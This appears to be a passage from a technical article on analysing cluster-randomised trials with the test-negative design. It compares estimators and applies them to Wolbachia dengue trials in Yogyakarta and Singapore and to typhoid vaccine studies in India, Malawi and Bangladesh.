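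The estimate's standard error depends on how much L varies between clusters in the same arm. If s² is that variance and m is the number of clusters in the arm, the standard error is the square root of the sum of s² ÷ m for the treated arm and s² ÷ m for the untreated arm. The re-randomisation test also works particularly well with the log-contrast. If an ineffective intervention changes reporting, each cluster's L would have been the same under another draw, but its counts would have been different, so a test based on pooled counts is no longer exact.

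When a baseline characteristic predicts L, researchers can improve the estimate by subtracting the part of the difference between the arms that the characteristic explains. For example, if the treated clusters happen to be more crowded, and crowded clusters usually have more dengue relative to other fevers, the adjustment removes the treated arm's disadvantage.

The log-contrast also has weaknesses when counts are small. It is undefined if a cluster has no test-positives, because zero has no logarithm, and this becomes more likely the better the intervention works. Small nonzero counts bias it. If a cluster's count varies by chance around 5, the average of its logarithm is about 0.1 lower than log 5, but if the count varies around 20, the average is less than 0.03 below log 20. An effective intervention that leaves only a few cases in each treated cluster will therefore look slightly better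 than it is.

Every cluster also counts equally, whether it has 5,000 residents or 25,000. This doesn't affect what the method estimates if the relative risk is the same everywhere. If it varies, the method estimates the average of the clusters' log relative risks, and Wang and colleagues show that the usual confidence interval is then, if anything, too wide. But a health department may want to know the overall reduction in cases, which can be different. If the relative risk is 0.25 in half of the clusters and 1 in the other half, the method gives 0.5, an efficacy of 50%, whereas the total number of cases falls by 37.5% if all the clusters started with the same number.

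### Averaging fractions, and regression models

Jewell and colleagues had earlier proposed an estimator that also works cluster by cluster, using the fraction of patients who test positive:

T = average of Y ÷ (Y + Z) in treated clusters − average of Y ÷ (Y + Z) in untreated clusters

A change in reporting cancels in this fraction as well, so T averages zero for a useless intervention even if c varies. The difficulty is in turning T into a relative risk. Let r be the total number of test-negatives divided by the total number of test-positives. If the test-negatives split evenly between the arms and the clusters are otherwise alike, Anders and colleagues give the expected fractions as

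treated clusters: λ ÷ [λ + (r/2)(1 + λ)]

untreated clusters: 1 ÷ [1 + (r/2)(1 + λ)]

With r = 1 and λ = 0.5, these are 0.40 and 0.57. A researcher who observes a difference of −0.17 when r = 1 can solve the equations for λ and get 0.5.

Real clusters differ, however, and averaging their fractions can give a different result from calculating one fraction from their average counts. Suppose the intervention goes to one cluster of each kind among the same four, halving dengue there and leaving reporting unchanged. The fractions then average 0.19 in the treated clusters and 0.31 in the others, and the equations give a relative risk of 0.55. The pooled odds ratio and the log-contrast both give exactly the true value of 0.5 here.

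Many trial statisticians would instead fit a logistic regression to the individual patients:

log odds of testing positive = a + b × treated + d × baseline characteristics + u

The treatment variable is 1 or 0, and b is the estimate of log λ. In a mixed-effects model, u is a random deviation shared by all patients in a cluster. Generalised estimating equations (GEE) leave out u and account for the similarity between patients in the same cluster when calculating uncertainty. Both approaches can easily include patients' own characteristics, but they depend on assumptions about the form of the model that are hard to check. GEE also gives too many false positives when there are few clusters. Both approaches can be biased when c varies, probably because clusters with more patients get more weight and the number of patients depends on c.

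### A simulation with 24 clusters

Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials, using past counts of dengue and other fevers from the 24 Yogyakarta clusters, and compared all of these estimates except the case-only one. They had no data on how much relative ascertainment varies, so they drew a value between 0 and 1 for each cluster and kept it fixed. Coverage in the table is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true relative risk.

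| Estimator | Bias in log λ when λ = 1 / 0.6 / 0.2 | Coverage when λ = 1 / 0.6 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled odds ratio | 0.14 / 0.14 / 0.14 | 91% / 89% / 92% |
| Test-positive fraction | 0.00 / 0.08 / 0.34 | 94% / 94% / 88% |
| Mixed-effects model | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.07 | 91% / 91% / 89% |
| GEE | 0.14 / 0.13 / 0.11 | 86% / 86% / 87% |
| Log-contrast | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 94% / 94% / 94% |
| Log-contrast, adjusted for population | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 94% / 94% / 94% |

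A bias of 0.14 turns a relative risk of 0.6 into about 0.69, so an intervention with 40% efficacy would typically appear to have 31%. The test-positive fraction is accurate when the intervention has no effect, but its bias is largest when the intervention works well. A bias of 0.34 then turns a relative risk of 0.2 into 0.28.

Removing the bias did not reduce precision compared with the pooled odds ratio, with standard errors of 0.31 and 0.32. Adjusting for population reduced the variance of the log-contrast by another 24%, but Wang and colleagues had deliberately made population a good predictor. None of the methods had high power. When the true efficacy was 40%, the log-contrast detected an effect in 35% of the trials, or 47% with the adjustment.

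The simulated changes in reporting were drastic. They were drawn from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half, which puts about a fifth of clusters below 0.1, meaning that over 90% of patients stop seeking care, and another fifth above 0.9. It is hard to imagine a mosquito release having that effect. The size of the bias also depends on which clusters get the low values, and it varied when Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 other draws. So the figure of 0.14 is not a forecast for real trials. On the actual Yogyakarta data, all six methods gave relative risks between 0.23 and 0.26. The reason to use the log-contrast is that it doesn't require researchers to know how c varies, which they can't observe.

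### Partial exposure

People who live in a treated cluster may work outside it, and mosquitoes cross the boundary in both directions. Johnson, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal effects on dengue incidence based on a large cluster randomized study*, warn that because of such movement, comparing clusters as assigned may not measure the full effect of the intervention. Similarly, when some people in a cluster trial don't take up what their cluster was assigned, a comparison by assignment underestimates efficacy, as Edwards, Thompson and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical inference for a complier average causal effect in cluster randomised trials*.

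The Yogyakarta researchers gave each patient an exposure score between 0 and 1, based on where the patient had been just before falling ill and what share of the mosquitoes there carried *Wolbachia*. The cluster averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.75 in the treated arm and from 0.22 to 0.44 in the untreated arm, not close to the scores of 1 and 0 that the design assumes.

Simply comparing people with high and low scores would throw away the benefit of randomisation, because people who rarely leave their neighbourhood differ from those who travel. Wang and colleagues instead treat the assignment as an instrument, meaning something random that changes people's exposure and affects the outcome only through it. They assume that L changes in a straight line with exposure:

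L = L at zero exposure + β × exposure

For any proposed value of β, the researchers subtract β × exposure from each cluster's L. If the value is right, the remainder is the L that the cluster would have had with no exposure, and it should not differ systematically between the arms. The values that pass this test form the confidence interval.

The calculation roughly divides the effect of assignment by the difference in exposure. Suppose assignment halves dengue, so log λ is −0.69, and raises average exposure from 0.3 to 0.7. Then β is −0.69 ÷ 0.4, or −1.73, and going from no exposure to full exposure would give a relative risk of 0.18, which is an efficacy of 82%, compared with 50% by assignment.

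For Yogyakarta, Wang and colleagues estimated β at −3.42 (95% interval −4.56 to −2.34), so an increase of 0.1 in exposure multiplies the relative risk by about 0.71. Every cluster's average exposure was between 0.22 and 0.75. Full exposure would prevent 97% of dengue if the line stayed straight outside that range, but the data don't show that it does.

Assignment also fails as an instrument if it affects dengue in some other way, for instance if residents who know about the releases stop using repellent. A change in care-seeking is not a problem if it is the same for both illnesses, because it cancels in L.

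### When every cluster eventually gets the intervention

In a stepped-wedge trial, all the clusters start without the intervention, and groups of clusters receive it in random order until every cluster has it. This suits a government that intends to cover the whole city but can't do it all at once.

Stepped wedge trials are difficult to analyse because treatment becomes more common over time. Jewell (2019), in *Stepped Wedge Test-Negative Trials*, points out that total cases in treated periods minus total cases in untreated periods is not zero on average, even when the intervention does nothing. For example, a trial might have four clusters over five years, with none treated in the first year and one more treated each year after that. Suppose dengue cases across the city rise from 40 in the first year to 80, 120, 160 and 200 in the following years, for reasons unrelated to the intervention.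 Treated and untreated clusters each accumulate ten cluster-years, but on average 400 cases fall in the treated ones and 200 in the untreated ones. Test-negatives would correct this only if other fevers rose at the same rate.

The remedy is to compare clusters only with others in the same period. *Robust analysis of stepped wedge trials using cluster-level summaries within periods* sets out this approach for stepped-wedge trials in general, and Wang and colleagues apply it to the log-contrast:

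estimate of log λ = sum over periods of w × (average L in treated clusters − average L in untreated clusters)

The weights w add up to one. Periods in which all or none of the clusters have the intervention are excluded because there is nothing to compare. Equal weights are the simple choice. The weights that give the most precise estimate depend on how strongly each cluster's L is correlated from one period to the next, which is hard to estimate from a few clusters.

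Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated trials with 24 clusters and nine periods, in which three more clusters started the intervention at each step. The log-contrast was again unbiased, with coverage of 94% to 95%. The best weights reduced its variance by 27%, but calculating them required assuming that the true relative risk was already known. The regression models detected an efficacy of 40% in practically every simulated trial, while the log-contrast with equal weights detected it in 70% of them. The models' extra power came from the assumption that dengue follows the same trend in every cluster. The simulated data violated that assumption, and the models' coverage fell to 87% to 91%.

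For dengue, a stepped-wedge trial is usually a weaker choice than an ordinary two-arm trial. *Considerations in the Design of Clinical Trials to Test Novel Entomological Approaches* finds that the two-arm trial needs a substantially smaller sample. *EVITA Dengue*, the protocol of a *Wolbachia* trial in Brazil, attributes the difference to how much dengue varies from place to place and from year to year, and adds that a stepped-wedge design leaves less flexibility to change the length of follow-up. Wang and colleagues' version also assumes that the intervention takes full effect at once and stays equally effective over time. An intervention that relies on mosquitoes spreading a bacterium through the wild population will not meet that assumption in the early months, so the estimate would mix the full effect with periods in which the intervention had barely begun to work.

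## Dengue and typhoid trials that used the design

The Yogyakarta researchers left this early period out of their main analysis. Field workers put out *Wolbachia*-carrying mosquito eggs in the 12 treated clusters between March and December 2017, and the analysis includes only patients who came to a clinic on or after 8 January 2018. Over the next 27 months, typically 96% of the *Aedes aegypti* caught in a treated cluster carried the bacterium. The results appear in *Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue* (Utarini, Indriani and colleagues, 2021).

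### Screening and testing in Yogyakarta

Staff at 18 government clinics screened 53,924 patients and enrolled 8,144. Participants had to be between 3 and 45 years old and to have slept in the study area for the ten nights before they fell ill. They also had to have had a fever for one to four days, which was early enough for a blood test to find the virus. Staff turned away anyone whose symptoms pointed to a particular cause, such as pneumonia or an ear infection, so the remaining patients seemed to themselves and their doctors to have much the same illness.

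The laboratory tested one blood sample from each participant for genetic material from the dengue, Zika and chikungunya viruses, and for NS1, a protein that the dengue virus produces. Patients with dengue genetic material or NS1 counted as test-positive. Test-negative patients had to be negative on all of these tests and have no dengue antibodies, since antibodies could indicate an infection that the other tests had missed. The researchers left out patients who fitted neither definition, including four with chikungunya. They found no Zika, so Zika and chikungunya were too rare for *Wolbachia*'s effect on them to matter. The laboratory did no further tests, so nobody knows which illnesses the test-negative patients had.

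| | Treated clusters | Untreated clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 3,721 | 4,423 |
| Analysed | 2,905 | 3,401 |
| Test-positive | 67 | 318 |
| Test-negative | 2,838 | 3,083 |

The odds ratio is (67/2,838) ÷ (318/3,083), or 0.23, which gives an efficacy of 77.1% (95% confidence interval 65.3% to 84.9%). The exclusions removed 22% of participants in the treated arm and 23% in the untreated arm, but counting all of them as test-negative would lower the efficacy only to 76%.

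The p-value of 0.004 was the lowest the trial could have produced. A computer had generated 100,000 random assignments, and the researchers kept the 247 that met their balancing rules, such as keeping each arm's past rate of other fevers within 5% of the overall rate. A coin toss then decided which half of the clusters would get the mosquitoes, so there were 494 possible assignments, and the most extreme result would have a two-sided p-value of 2/494.

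In the 2022 re-analysis by Wang and colleagues, six estimators gave estimates between 0.23 and 0.26. The 95% intervals were 0.13 to 0.40 for the pooled odds ratio and 0.18 to 0.40 for the log-contrast. The close agreement between the estimates suggests that uneven changes in reporting between clusters were a small problem in Yogyakarta. It does not test the design's two basic assumptions, because all six estimators depend on them.

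### Did people in Yogyakarta stop going to the clinic?

Utarini and colleagues found no evidence that the releases had changed care-seeking, because similar numbers of eligible patients enrolled from each arm. If residents of treated clusters had become less likely to see a doctor, fewer of them would have enrolled with other fevers.

Total enrolment, which was 16% lower in the treated arm, is a poor measure of this because it includes the dengue cases that the intervention was meant to prevent. The number of test-negatives was only 8% lower. A difference in population could explain that, since the balancing rules allowed either arm to have between 45% and 55% of the residents, and the treated arm supplied 48% of the test-negatives.

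With 24 clusters, such a comparison can't rule out a modest change in care-seeking, but a modest change would have little effect on the result. The case counts alone give an efficacy of 79%, so the correction moved the estimate by two percentage points. Care-seeking could explain the whole result only if about four in five dengue patients in the treated clusters had not sought care while people with other fevers still did.

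Utarini and colleagues think most residents of treated clusters did not know their assignment. The mosquito release containers had stood in a minority of homes, for a limited time in 2017. But the project had run a mass communications campaign, and according to the protocol, *The AWED trial*, the researchers made the final draw assigning clusters to treatment in front of community leaders.

The hospital figures are harder to interpret. Staff telephoned participants two to three weeks after enrolment to ask whether they had been in hospital. Thirteen dengue patients from the treated arm and 102 from the untreated arm had been, and Utarini and colleagues report an efficacy of 86.2% against dengue that leads to a hospital stay. But subtracting the dengue patients from the trial's totals shows that hospital stays were also less common among test-negatives in the treated arm (68 of 2,838, or 2.4%)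 than in the untreated arm (112 of 3,083, or 3.6%).

The 86.2% figure comes from comparing hospitalised dengue patients with all test-negatives. Comparing them with hospitalised test-negatives gives (13/68) ÷ (102/112) = 0.21, an efficacy of 79%. So the intervention may not protect much better against severe dengue than against dengue in general. The treated clusters had fewer hospitalised test-negatives (68 against 112). People there may have been less likely to go into hospital for a fever of any cause, or some of the hospitalised test-negatives may have had dengue that the tests missed. Chance differences between clusters could also have contributed.

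### Mosquitoes and people that crossed the boundaries

The Yogyakarta clusters had no buffer zones. The researchers drew boundaries along roads and rivers where they could, but *Wolbachia* still spread into untreated areas. Dufault, Tanamas and colleagues (2024) report in *Reanalysis of cluster randomised trial data to account for exposure misclassification* that 15% of the mosquitoes trapped in the untreated clusters carried it, and that the share rose markedly in the final year.

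The main analysis ignores this and classifies patients by the assignment of their home cluster, so it probably underestimates the effect. *Update to the AWED (Applying Wolbachia to Eliminate Dengue) trial study protocol* (Anders, Indriani and colleagues, 2020) added a rule for stopping the trial early if five untreated clusters became contaminated. A cluster counted as contaminated if over half of its mosquitoes carried *Wolbachia* in two monthly checks within six months, and over half of its traps had caught some. The researchers expected the loss of three clusters to reduce the trial's power by about 7%. The Covid pandemic stopped enrolment in March 2020, when the trial had 385 of the planned 400 dengue cases.

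Dufault and colleagues used travel histories to limit the analysis to the 3,114 patients who had spent the whole period in areas with the same assignment as their home. Efficacy among them was about 81% (66% to 89%). In a second analysis, they estimated the share of mosquitoes with *Wolbachia* in each 100-metre square of the city and used these estimates to calculate each patient's exposure. Patients with an exposure of at least 80% had 83% less dengue (72% to 88%) than those below 20%.

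Neither analysis has the full protection of randomisation. For instance, 65% of the adults had spent time more than a kilometre from home, compared with only 29% of children aged three to five. Even so, both results suggest that contamination lowered the measured efficacy by only a few percentage points. They also suggest that the 97% efficacy implied by Wang and colleagues' straight line for full exposure is too high, although the two teams measured exposure differently.

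### Singapore: a trial without participants

*Dengue Suppression by Male Wolbachia-Infected Mosquitoes* (Lim, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Singapore that used the bacterium differently. Workers released only males. When these mate with wild females that don't carry *Wolbachia*, the offspring do not survive, so the mosquito population shrinks. The males live only a few days, so the releases continued twice a week for two years. Eight of the trial's 15 clusters of high-rise public housing received mosquitoes. The clusters were at least 700 metres apart, a distance that included strips around them where workers could also release mosquitoes. The average number of females per trap fell from 0.18 to 0.04 in the treated clusters and rose from 0.19 to 0.28 in the others.

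The researchers took dengue test results and each patient's address from a national database in Singapore, and enrolled no participants. The country's Ministry of Health advises doctors to test patients for dengue if they have compatible symptoms. The database contained 86% of the dengue cases that doctors and laboratories reported to the government during the trial.

Among people tested after at least three months of releases, 457 of 6,743 in the treated clusters had dengue, compared with 1,717 of 8,125 in the control clusters. After weighting the data to balance the arms on characteristics such as age, building height and rainfall, Lim and colleagues estimated an efficacy of 71% (58% to 81%). Requiring at least six, nine or twelve months of releases also gave 71% or 72%, but these groups overlap, so the results are not independent confirmations. Including everyone tested from the first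 day of releases lowers the estimate to 65% (47% to 77%). Subtracting the later tests from this larger group gives an unweighted efficacy of only 37% for the first three months, presumably because the mosquito population took time to shrink.

The paper does not give results for the trial's other primary endpoint, the count of reported cases.

### Fewer negative tests in the treated clusters

The populations of the Singapore clusters are known, so the correction for reporting can be split into its parts. Lim and colleagues did not calculate these parts, but their published counts for all exposure durations are enough to do so.

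| | Treated clusters | Control clusters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 393,236 | 331,192 | |
| Tested positive | 787 | 2,402 | |
| Tested negative | 7,458 | 7,942 | |
| Positives per 1,000 residents | 2.00 | 7.25 | 0.28 |
| Negatives per 1,000 residents | 18.97 | 23.98 | 0.79 |

Treated clusters had 72% fewer positives per resident, but they also had 21% fewer negatives, although the intervention should not prevent other fevers. Dividing the ratio for positives (0.276) by the ratio for negatives (0.791) gives an odds ratio of 0.35 and an efficacy of 65%, the same as Lim and colleagues' weighted estimate. A researcher without data on test-negatives would report an efficacy of 72%, which matches the published 72% for six months or more only by coincidence.

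One possible explanation is that people in the treated clusters became less likely to see a doctor about a fever, since the trial was unblinded and they could have known about the releases. If this reduction was the same for people with and without dengue, the 65% estimate is correct.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers assembled the data. They excluded 763 people in the treated clusters and 449 in the control clusters because of incomplete records. Even if all of them had tested negative and been kept in the analysis, negatives per resident would still be 17% lower in the treated clusters. The counting periods also differed. The control count started on the first day of the trial, but each treated cluster's count started only when its own releases began, and the start dates were spread over eight weeks. A treated cluster therefore lost at most seven of about 111 weeks, or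 6% of its tests if testing was steady. Both problems would remove positives as well as negatives, so their effects would largely cancel in the odds ratio.

Missed dengue cases could also explain part of the gap in negatives, because they are counted as negatives and become rarer when dengue does. They could explain the whole gap only if the tests missed almost half of all dengue cases, since there were 5.0 fewer negatives per 1,000 residents and 5.3 fewer positives.

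With only 15 clusters, the treated ones may have had fewer fevers or fewer doctors by chance. Records from before the trial make a long-standing difference less likely. The treated and control clusters had 184 and 188 dengue cases per 100,000 residents a year, and 18.0% and 19.9% of their dengue tests were positive. These figures imply that the treated clusters had slightly more negative tests per resident than the control clusters, though the case and test figures cover slightly different years.

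Doctors who had not seen dengue for months may also have stopped considering it when a patient had a mild fever. The correction still works if this reduced testing by the same proportion for dengue and for other fevers. But if doctors kept testing patients with typical dengue symptoms and stopped testing the doubtful cases, negatives would have fallen more than positives. The correction would then be too strong, and the true efficacy would be closer to 72%. The published counts don't show which happened, but the two efficacy estimates differ by only seven percentage points.

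### A phased typhoid campaign in Navi Mumbai

In 2018 the Indian city of Navi Mumbai began vaccinating children aged 9 months to 14 years against typhoid. It planned two phases, which created a comparison group. The city has 22 health posts, each serving a defined area. Eleven of these areas were chosen at random for the first phase (da Silva, Date and colleagues, 2023, *Population structure and antimicrobial resistance patterns of Salmonella Typhi and Paratyphi A*). The planners stratified the areas by the share of residents living in informal settlements (Borhade, LeBoa and colleagues, 2024, *Factors Influencing Vaccine Receipt During a 2018 Pediatric Typhoid Conjugate Vaccine Campaign*). The second phase was due two years later, but the pandemic delayed it indefinitely.

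Hoffman and colleagues (2023) estimated that the campaign reduced typhoid in the first-phase communities by 56% (25% to 74%). They compared how often children whose blood cultures grew typhoid bacteria and children whose cultures did not lived in those communities. The estimate measures the campaign's effect on communities where many children remained unvaccinated, so it should be lower than the protection the vaccine gives one child.

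How much lower depends on coverage, which is uncertain. The campaign vaccinated about 113,420 children. *Delivery cost of the first public sector introduction of typhoid conjugate vaccine* gives a target population of 159,831, which makes the coverage 71%. In a household survey, however, Borhade and colleagues found that only 56.5% of children in the first-phase areas had received the vaccine in the campaign, ranging from 34% to 76% across health posts. Parents may have forgotten, or the survey may have missed some vaccinated families. In the second-phase areas, 7.9% of children had received a typhoid conjugate vaccine, which was sold privately.

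In *Field Effectiveness of a Typhoid Conjugate Vaccine*, Date, LeBoa and colleagues (2024) estimated that the vaccine was 83.7% effective (45.0% to 95.3%) in the children who received it. If it protected only those children, the campaign should have prevented 47% of cases at the lower coverage figure and 59% at the higher one. The estimated reduction of 56% lies between these, but its interval is too wide to show whether unvaccinated children also benefited from living among vaccinated ones.

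Date and colleagues' estimate comes from an ordinary case-control study. Three of the 35 children with typhoid had been vaccinated, compared with 53 of the 140 controls, who were children of similar age from the household survey. The cases had all reached a hospital or clinic that took a blood culture, while the controls had not had a recent fever, so a difference in care-seeking could bias the result.

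Income could also bias a comparison of vaccinated with unvaccinated children, and in Navi Mumbai the direction of the bias would depend on the area. Borhade and colleagues found that in the first-phase areas, the richest third of households had 39% lower odds of campaign vaccination than the poorest third. In the second-phase areas, where families had to buy the vaccine, the richest third had more than twice the odds of the poorest. Comparing areas by their assigned phase avoids this problem, although with only 22 areas, chance differences could remain.

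Infections also cross the boundaries. Da Silva and colleagues sequenced 174 typhoid samples from Navi Mumbai and found that the odds of two infections being closely related fell by 28% with each kilometre between the patients' homes, which suggests that much of the spread is local. But the most common type had repeatedly arrived from elsewhere in India, including neighbouring Mumbai, and a campaign in Navi Mumbai would not prevent infections there.

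### What the researchers collected themselves

In all three trials, patients sought care on their own, but the researchers did different amounts of work after that. Wang and colleagues call the Yogyakarta system "study-initiated" passive surveillance. Research staff worked in the clinics for over two years, where they asked for consent, took blood and recorded patients' travel. They screened about 140 patients for every dengue case in the analysis. This let them test every participant by the same rules, whatever the doctor suspected, exclude chikungunya cases from the comparison group, and study the effect of movement between clusters.

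Lim and colleagues had none of this control, and most of their patients were tested with a quick combined test for NS1 and antibodies. But they had 3,189 dengue cases, eight times as many as in Yogyakarta, from people of all ages. This was possible because Singapore already had a national network of laboratories, doctors who routinely test for dengue, and a law that allows such data to be used without individual consent.

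The Navi Mumbai researchers recruited children with suspected typhoid at six hospitals and offered them a blood culture. They also recruited confirmed cases from a large private laboratory. Because the city already planned to vaccinate in phases, they could evaluate a real public programme with imperfect coverage.

Yogyakarta also has a fully passive record. Its hospitals report patients with dengue haemorrhagic fever, a severe form of the disease, to the health office, often without a laboratory test. In *Impact of randomised wmel Wolbachia deployments on notified dengue cases*, Indriani, Tanamas and colleagues (2023) analysed these reports from 2006 to 2022 and found 83% fewer cases (80% to 86%) in fully treated areas than in untreated ones. The reports included no test-negative patients, and 19 of the 35 administrative districts contained parts of both treated and untreated clusters.

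The hospital estimate is close to the trial's 77%, but the two are not strictly comparable because the hospital analysis relies partly on comparing each district before and after treatment. The estimate was smaller when Indriani and colleagues used only the period in which the city had both treated and untreated areas. The reduction for ordinary dengue fever was lower, at 69%, probably because doctors more often mistake other illnesses for it. The uncorrected reports probably came close to the trial's result because care-seeking in Yogyakarta had hardly changed, but the evidence that care-seeking was stable comes from the trial's test-negatives.

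## Checks against known answers, and errors in the test

Researchers can use ordinary vaccine trials to check whether the test-negative correction gives the right answer. They follow every participant in these trials, so they can calculate efficacy in the usual way, recalculate it using only the patients who took a test, and compare the two results. The dengue trials can't provide this check because nobody knows how much dengue the mosquitoes really prevented.

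### Re-analysing ordinary trials

*The test-negative design* (De Serres, Skowronski and colleagues, 2013) checks the method against four trials of a live flu vaccine and two of palivizumab, an antibody that protects infants against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). *Typhoid conjugate vaccine effectiveness in Malawi* (Liang, Driscoll and colleagues, 2022) uses a trial with 27,882 children. *Rotavirus vaccine effectiveness in low-income settings* (Schwartz, Halloran and colleagues, 2017) uses three trials of vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants.

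| Trial | Efficacy in the full trial | Test-negative estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flu, young children, first season | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Flu, many of the same children, second season | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Flu, toddlers | 63.8% | 62.3% |
| Flu, adults aged 60 and over | 43.1% | 41.0% |
| RSV, infants born early or with lung disease | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| RSV, children with heart disease | 45.3% | 42.1% |
| Typhoid, Malawi | 80.4% | 80.3% |
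| Rotavirus, South Africa and Malawi, first year of life | 61.2% | 58.2% |
| Rotavirus, Bangladesh and Vietnam | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Rotavirus, Ghana, Kenya and Mali | 39.3% | 51.9% |

The two columns agree closely except in the last row, but this is a weaker test of the method than it looks. The test-negative method divides the full trial's relative risk by the ratio of test-negatives per participant in the two groups, so the two results must agree whenever both groups have the same rate of test-negative illness. In a blinded, randomised trial, the groups will have the same rate unless the vaccine affects other illnesses or the rates differ by chance.

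So the re-analyses mainly check the assumption that the intervention leaves the test-negative illness alone. For the typhoid vaccine the evidence is good. In Malawi its efficacy against other fevers was −0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9% to 3.9%. In the first flu trial, 80% of the children in each group had at least one illness that tested negative for flu. (De Serres and colleagues also report a 14% excess of such illnesses among the vaccinated children, which their own counts don't bear out.)

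The re-analyses provide almost no evidence on whether the test-negative design corrects for bias from care-seeking, because the trials had no such bias to correct. In the flu trials, staff telephoned or visited participants at least weekly and took a swab whenever someone had a respiratory illness. In Malawi, parents had to bring a sick child to a clinic, but every child had received an injection, either the typhoid vaccine or one against meningitis, so the two groups had no reason to behave differently.

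The trial in Ghana, Kenya and Mali shows how the method can still fail. The two efficacy figures imply that vaccinated children had about a quarter more severe diarrhoea from other causes. In Ghana alone the excess was 49%. Schwartz and colleagues found that the gap between the estimates nearly disappeared when they counted only the rotavirus season in Ghana and Mali, and they recommend drawing test-negatives from the same period as the cases. That is sensible, but it isn't clear why the season should matter here, since randomisation should balance other kinds of diarrhoea all year round. Chance may explain much of the excess. A researcher who had data only on the tested patients, and didn't know that equal numbers of children had received vaccine and placebo, would have reported an efficacy of 52% with no sign that it was 13 percentage points too high.

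### The Bangladesh typhoid trial

A trial in Mirpur, a crowded part of Dhaka, provides a harder test because it included children whose families had turned down or missed vaccination. The researchers divided the area into 150 clusters and offered children a typhoid vaccine in half of them and a Japanese encephalitis vaccine in the other half. About two-thirds of the 62,025 eligible children received one of the vaccines. Eight clinics then offered a blood culture to every resident, vaccinated or not, who came with a fever of at least two days or a temperature of at least 38°C.

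Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed the same data in several ways in *The validity of test-negative design for assessment of typhoid conjugate vaccine protection*. The randomised comparison, between children who received the typhoid vaccine and those who received the other vaccine, gave an efficacy of 89% (81% to 93%). The researchers then analysed the data as a health department might if it had vaccinated a city and had no control group. Using only the typhoid-vaccine clusters, they followed vaccinated and unvaccinated children as two cohorts, and got 79% (70% to 86%).

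The rates of confirmed infection per 100,000 person-years show what went wrong with the cohorts.

| Children | Typhoid | Other bacterial infections |
|---|---|---|
| Received typhoid vaccine | 67 | 144 |
| Unvaccinated, same clusters | 303 | 43 |
| Received Japanese encephalitis vaccine | 621 | 138 |
| Unvaccinated, same clusters | 301 | 50 |

A Japanese encephalitis vaccine cannot cause or prevent typhoid, but people choose it in much the same way as the vaccine being tested. Epidemiologists call this a negative control exposure. Children who had it should have had about as much typhoid as their unvaccinated neighbours, but they had twice as much recorded typhoid (a ratio of 1.98 after adjustment, 1.56 to 2.52). The other bacterial infections serve as a negative control outcome, and vaccinated children had two to three times as many of them.

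The most likely explanation is that the clinics missed more illness among unvaccinated children, whose families brought them in less often. Feng and colleagues' counts give rates of about 56 cultures with no growth per 1,000 person-years among children who received the typhoid vaccine and about 33 among the unvaccinated. The cohort analysis therefore undercounted typhoid more among unvaccinated children, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

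The test-negative analysis corrects for this. In the typhoid-vaccine clusters, 22 vaccinated and 45 unvaccinated children's cultures grew typhoid, while 1,838 and 456 grew nothing:

(22 / 45) ÷ (1,838 / 456) = 0.12

That is an efficacy of 88% (79% to 93%), and adjusting for age, sanitation and distance to the clinic did not change it. Feng and colleagues got 90% (75% to 96%) when they used cultures that grew other bacteria as the test-negatives. In simulations, an ordinary case-control study, with controls from the community instead of the clinic, typically gave 70%, so it had the same bias as the cohort.

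The confidence intervals for 79% and 88% overlap, so these two figures are weak evidence on their own. The negative controls provide stronger evidence. The apparent doubling of typhoid after the Japanese encephalitis vaccine disappeared in the test-negative analysis, where the odds ratio was 1.04 (0.74 to 1.46).

Nobody measured care-seeking directly, and Feng and colleagues concede that the unvaccinated children may have been healthier, though their living conditions make that unlikely. The unvaccinated children may also have been away more, since about a third of them moved out of the area during the trial, compared with less than a quarter of the vaccinated children. Test-negatives can correct for differences in care-seeking, health or absence, as long as the difference reduces recorded cases of typhoid and other fevers by the same proportion.

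For an unblinded trial of whole districts, like the one in Yogyakarta, the main limitation of these re-analyses is that none of them tests whether test-negatives correct for new behaviour that the intervention causes. Correcting for such behaviour is the main purpose of test-negatives in a trial of this kind. The families in Mirpur differed in their habits before anyone offered them a vaccine, and because the trial was blinded, the vaccine gave them no reason to change.

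They also come from trials with a fixed rule about whom to test, whereas doctors in countries with typhoid usually order a culture only when they suspect typhoid. Feng and colleagues tried to imitate this practice by keeping only children with a clinical diagnosis of typhoid, and the estimate was 90%. This is only partly reassuring, because the doctors in the trial did not know which vaccine a child had received, and doctors in routine care often would.

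### What a faulty test does

Blood culture detects only about 59% of typhoid cases, but the estimates in Bangladesh and Malawi were still accurate. The explanation depends on the difference between a test's sensitivity, which is the share of target cases that it detects, and its specificity, which is the share of other patients that it correctly reports as negative.

Suppose clinics see 1,000 target cases and 4,000 other patients from the control arm, and 500 target cases and 4,000 other patients from the intervention arm. The true odds ratio is 0.50.

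| Test | Positives, control and intervention | Negatives, control and intervention | Odds ratio | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,000 and 500 | 4,000 and 4,000 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Misses 40% of target cases | 600 and 300 | 4,400 and 4,200 | 0.52 | 48% |
| Wrongly flags 5% of the others | 1,200 and 700 | 3,800 and 3,800 | 0.58 | 42% |
| Both errors | 800 and 500 | 4,200 and 4,000 | 0.66 | 34% |

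Missing 40% of target cases in both arms leaves the ratio of positives unchanged, as equal under-reporting does. It distorts the estimate only because the missed cases are counted as negatives, and adding 400 cases to 4,000 negatives makes little difference. The 200 false positives in each arm distort the estimate more, because they make up a sixth of the positives in the control arm and more than a quarter in the intervention arm.

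How much test errors distort the estimate depends on how common the target disease is. Here each arm always has 4,000 patients without the target disease, and the true odds ratio is always 0.50.

| Target cases, control and intervention | Odds ratio if the test misses 40% | Odds ratio if the test wrongly flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 8,000 and 4,000 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

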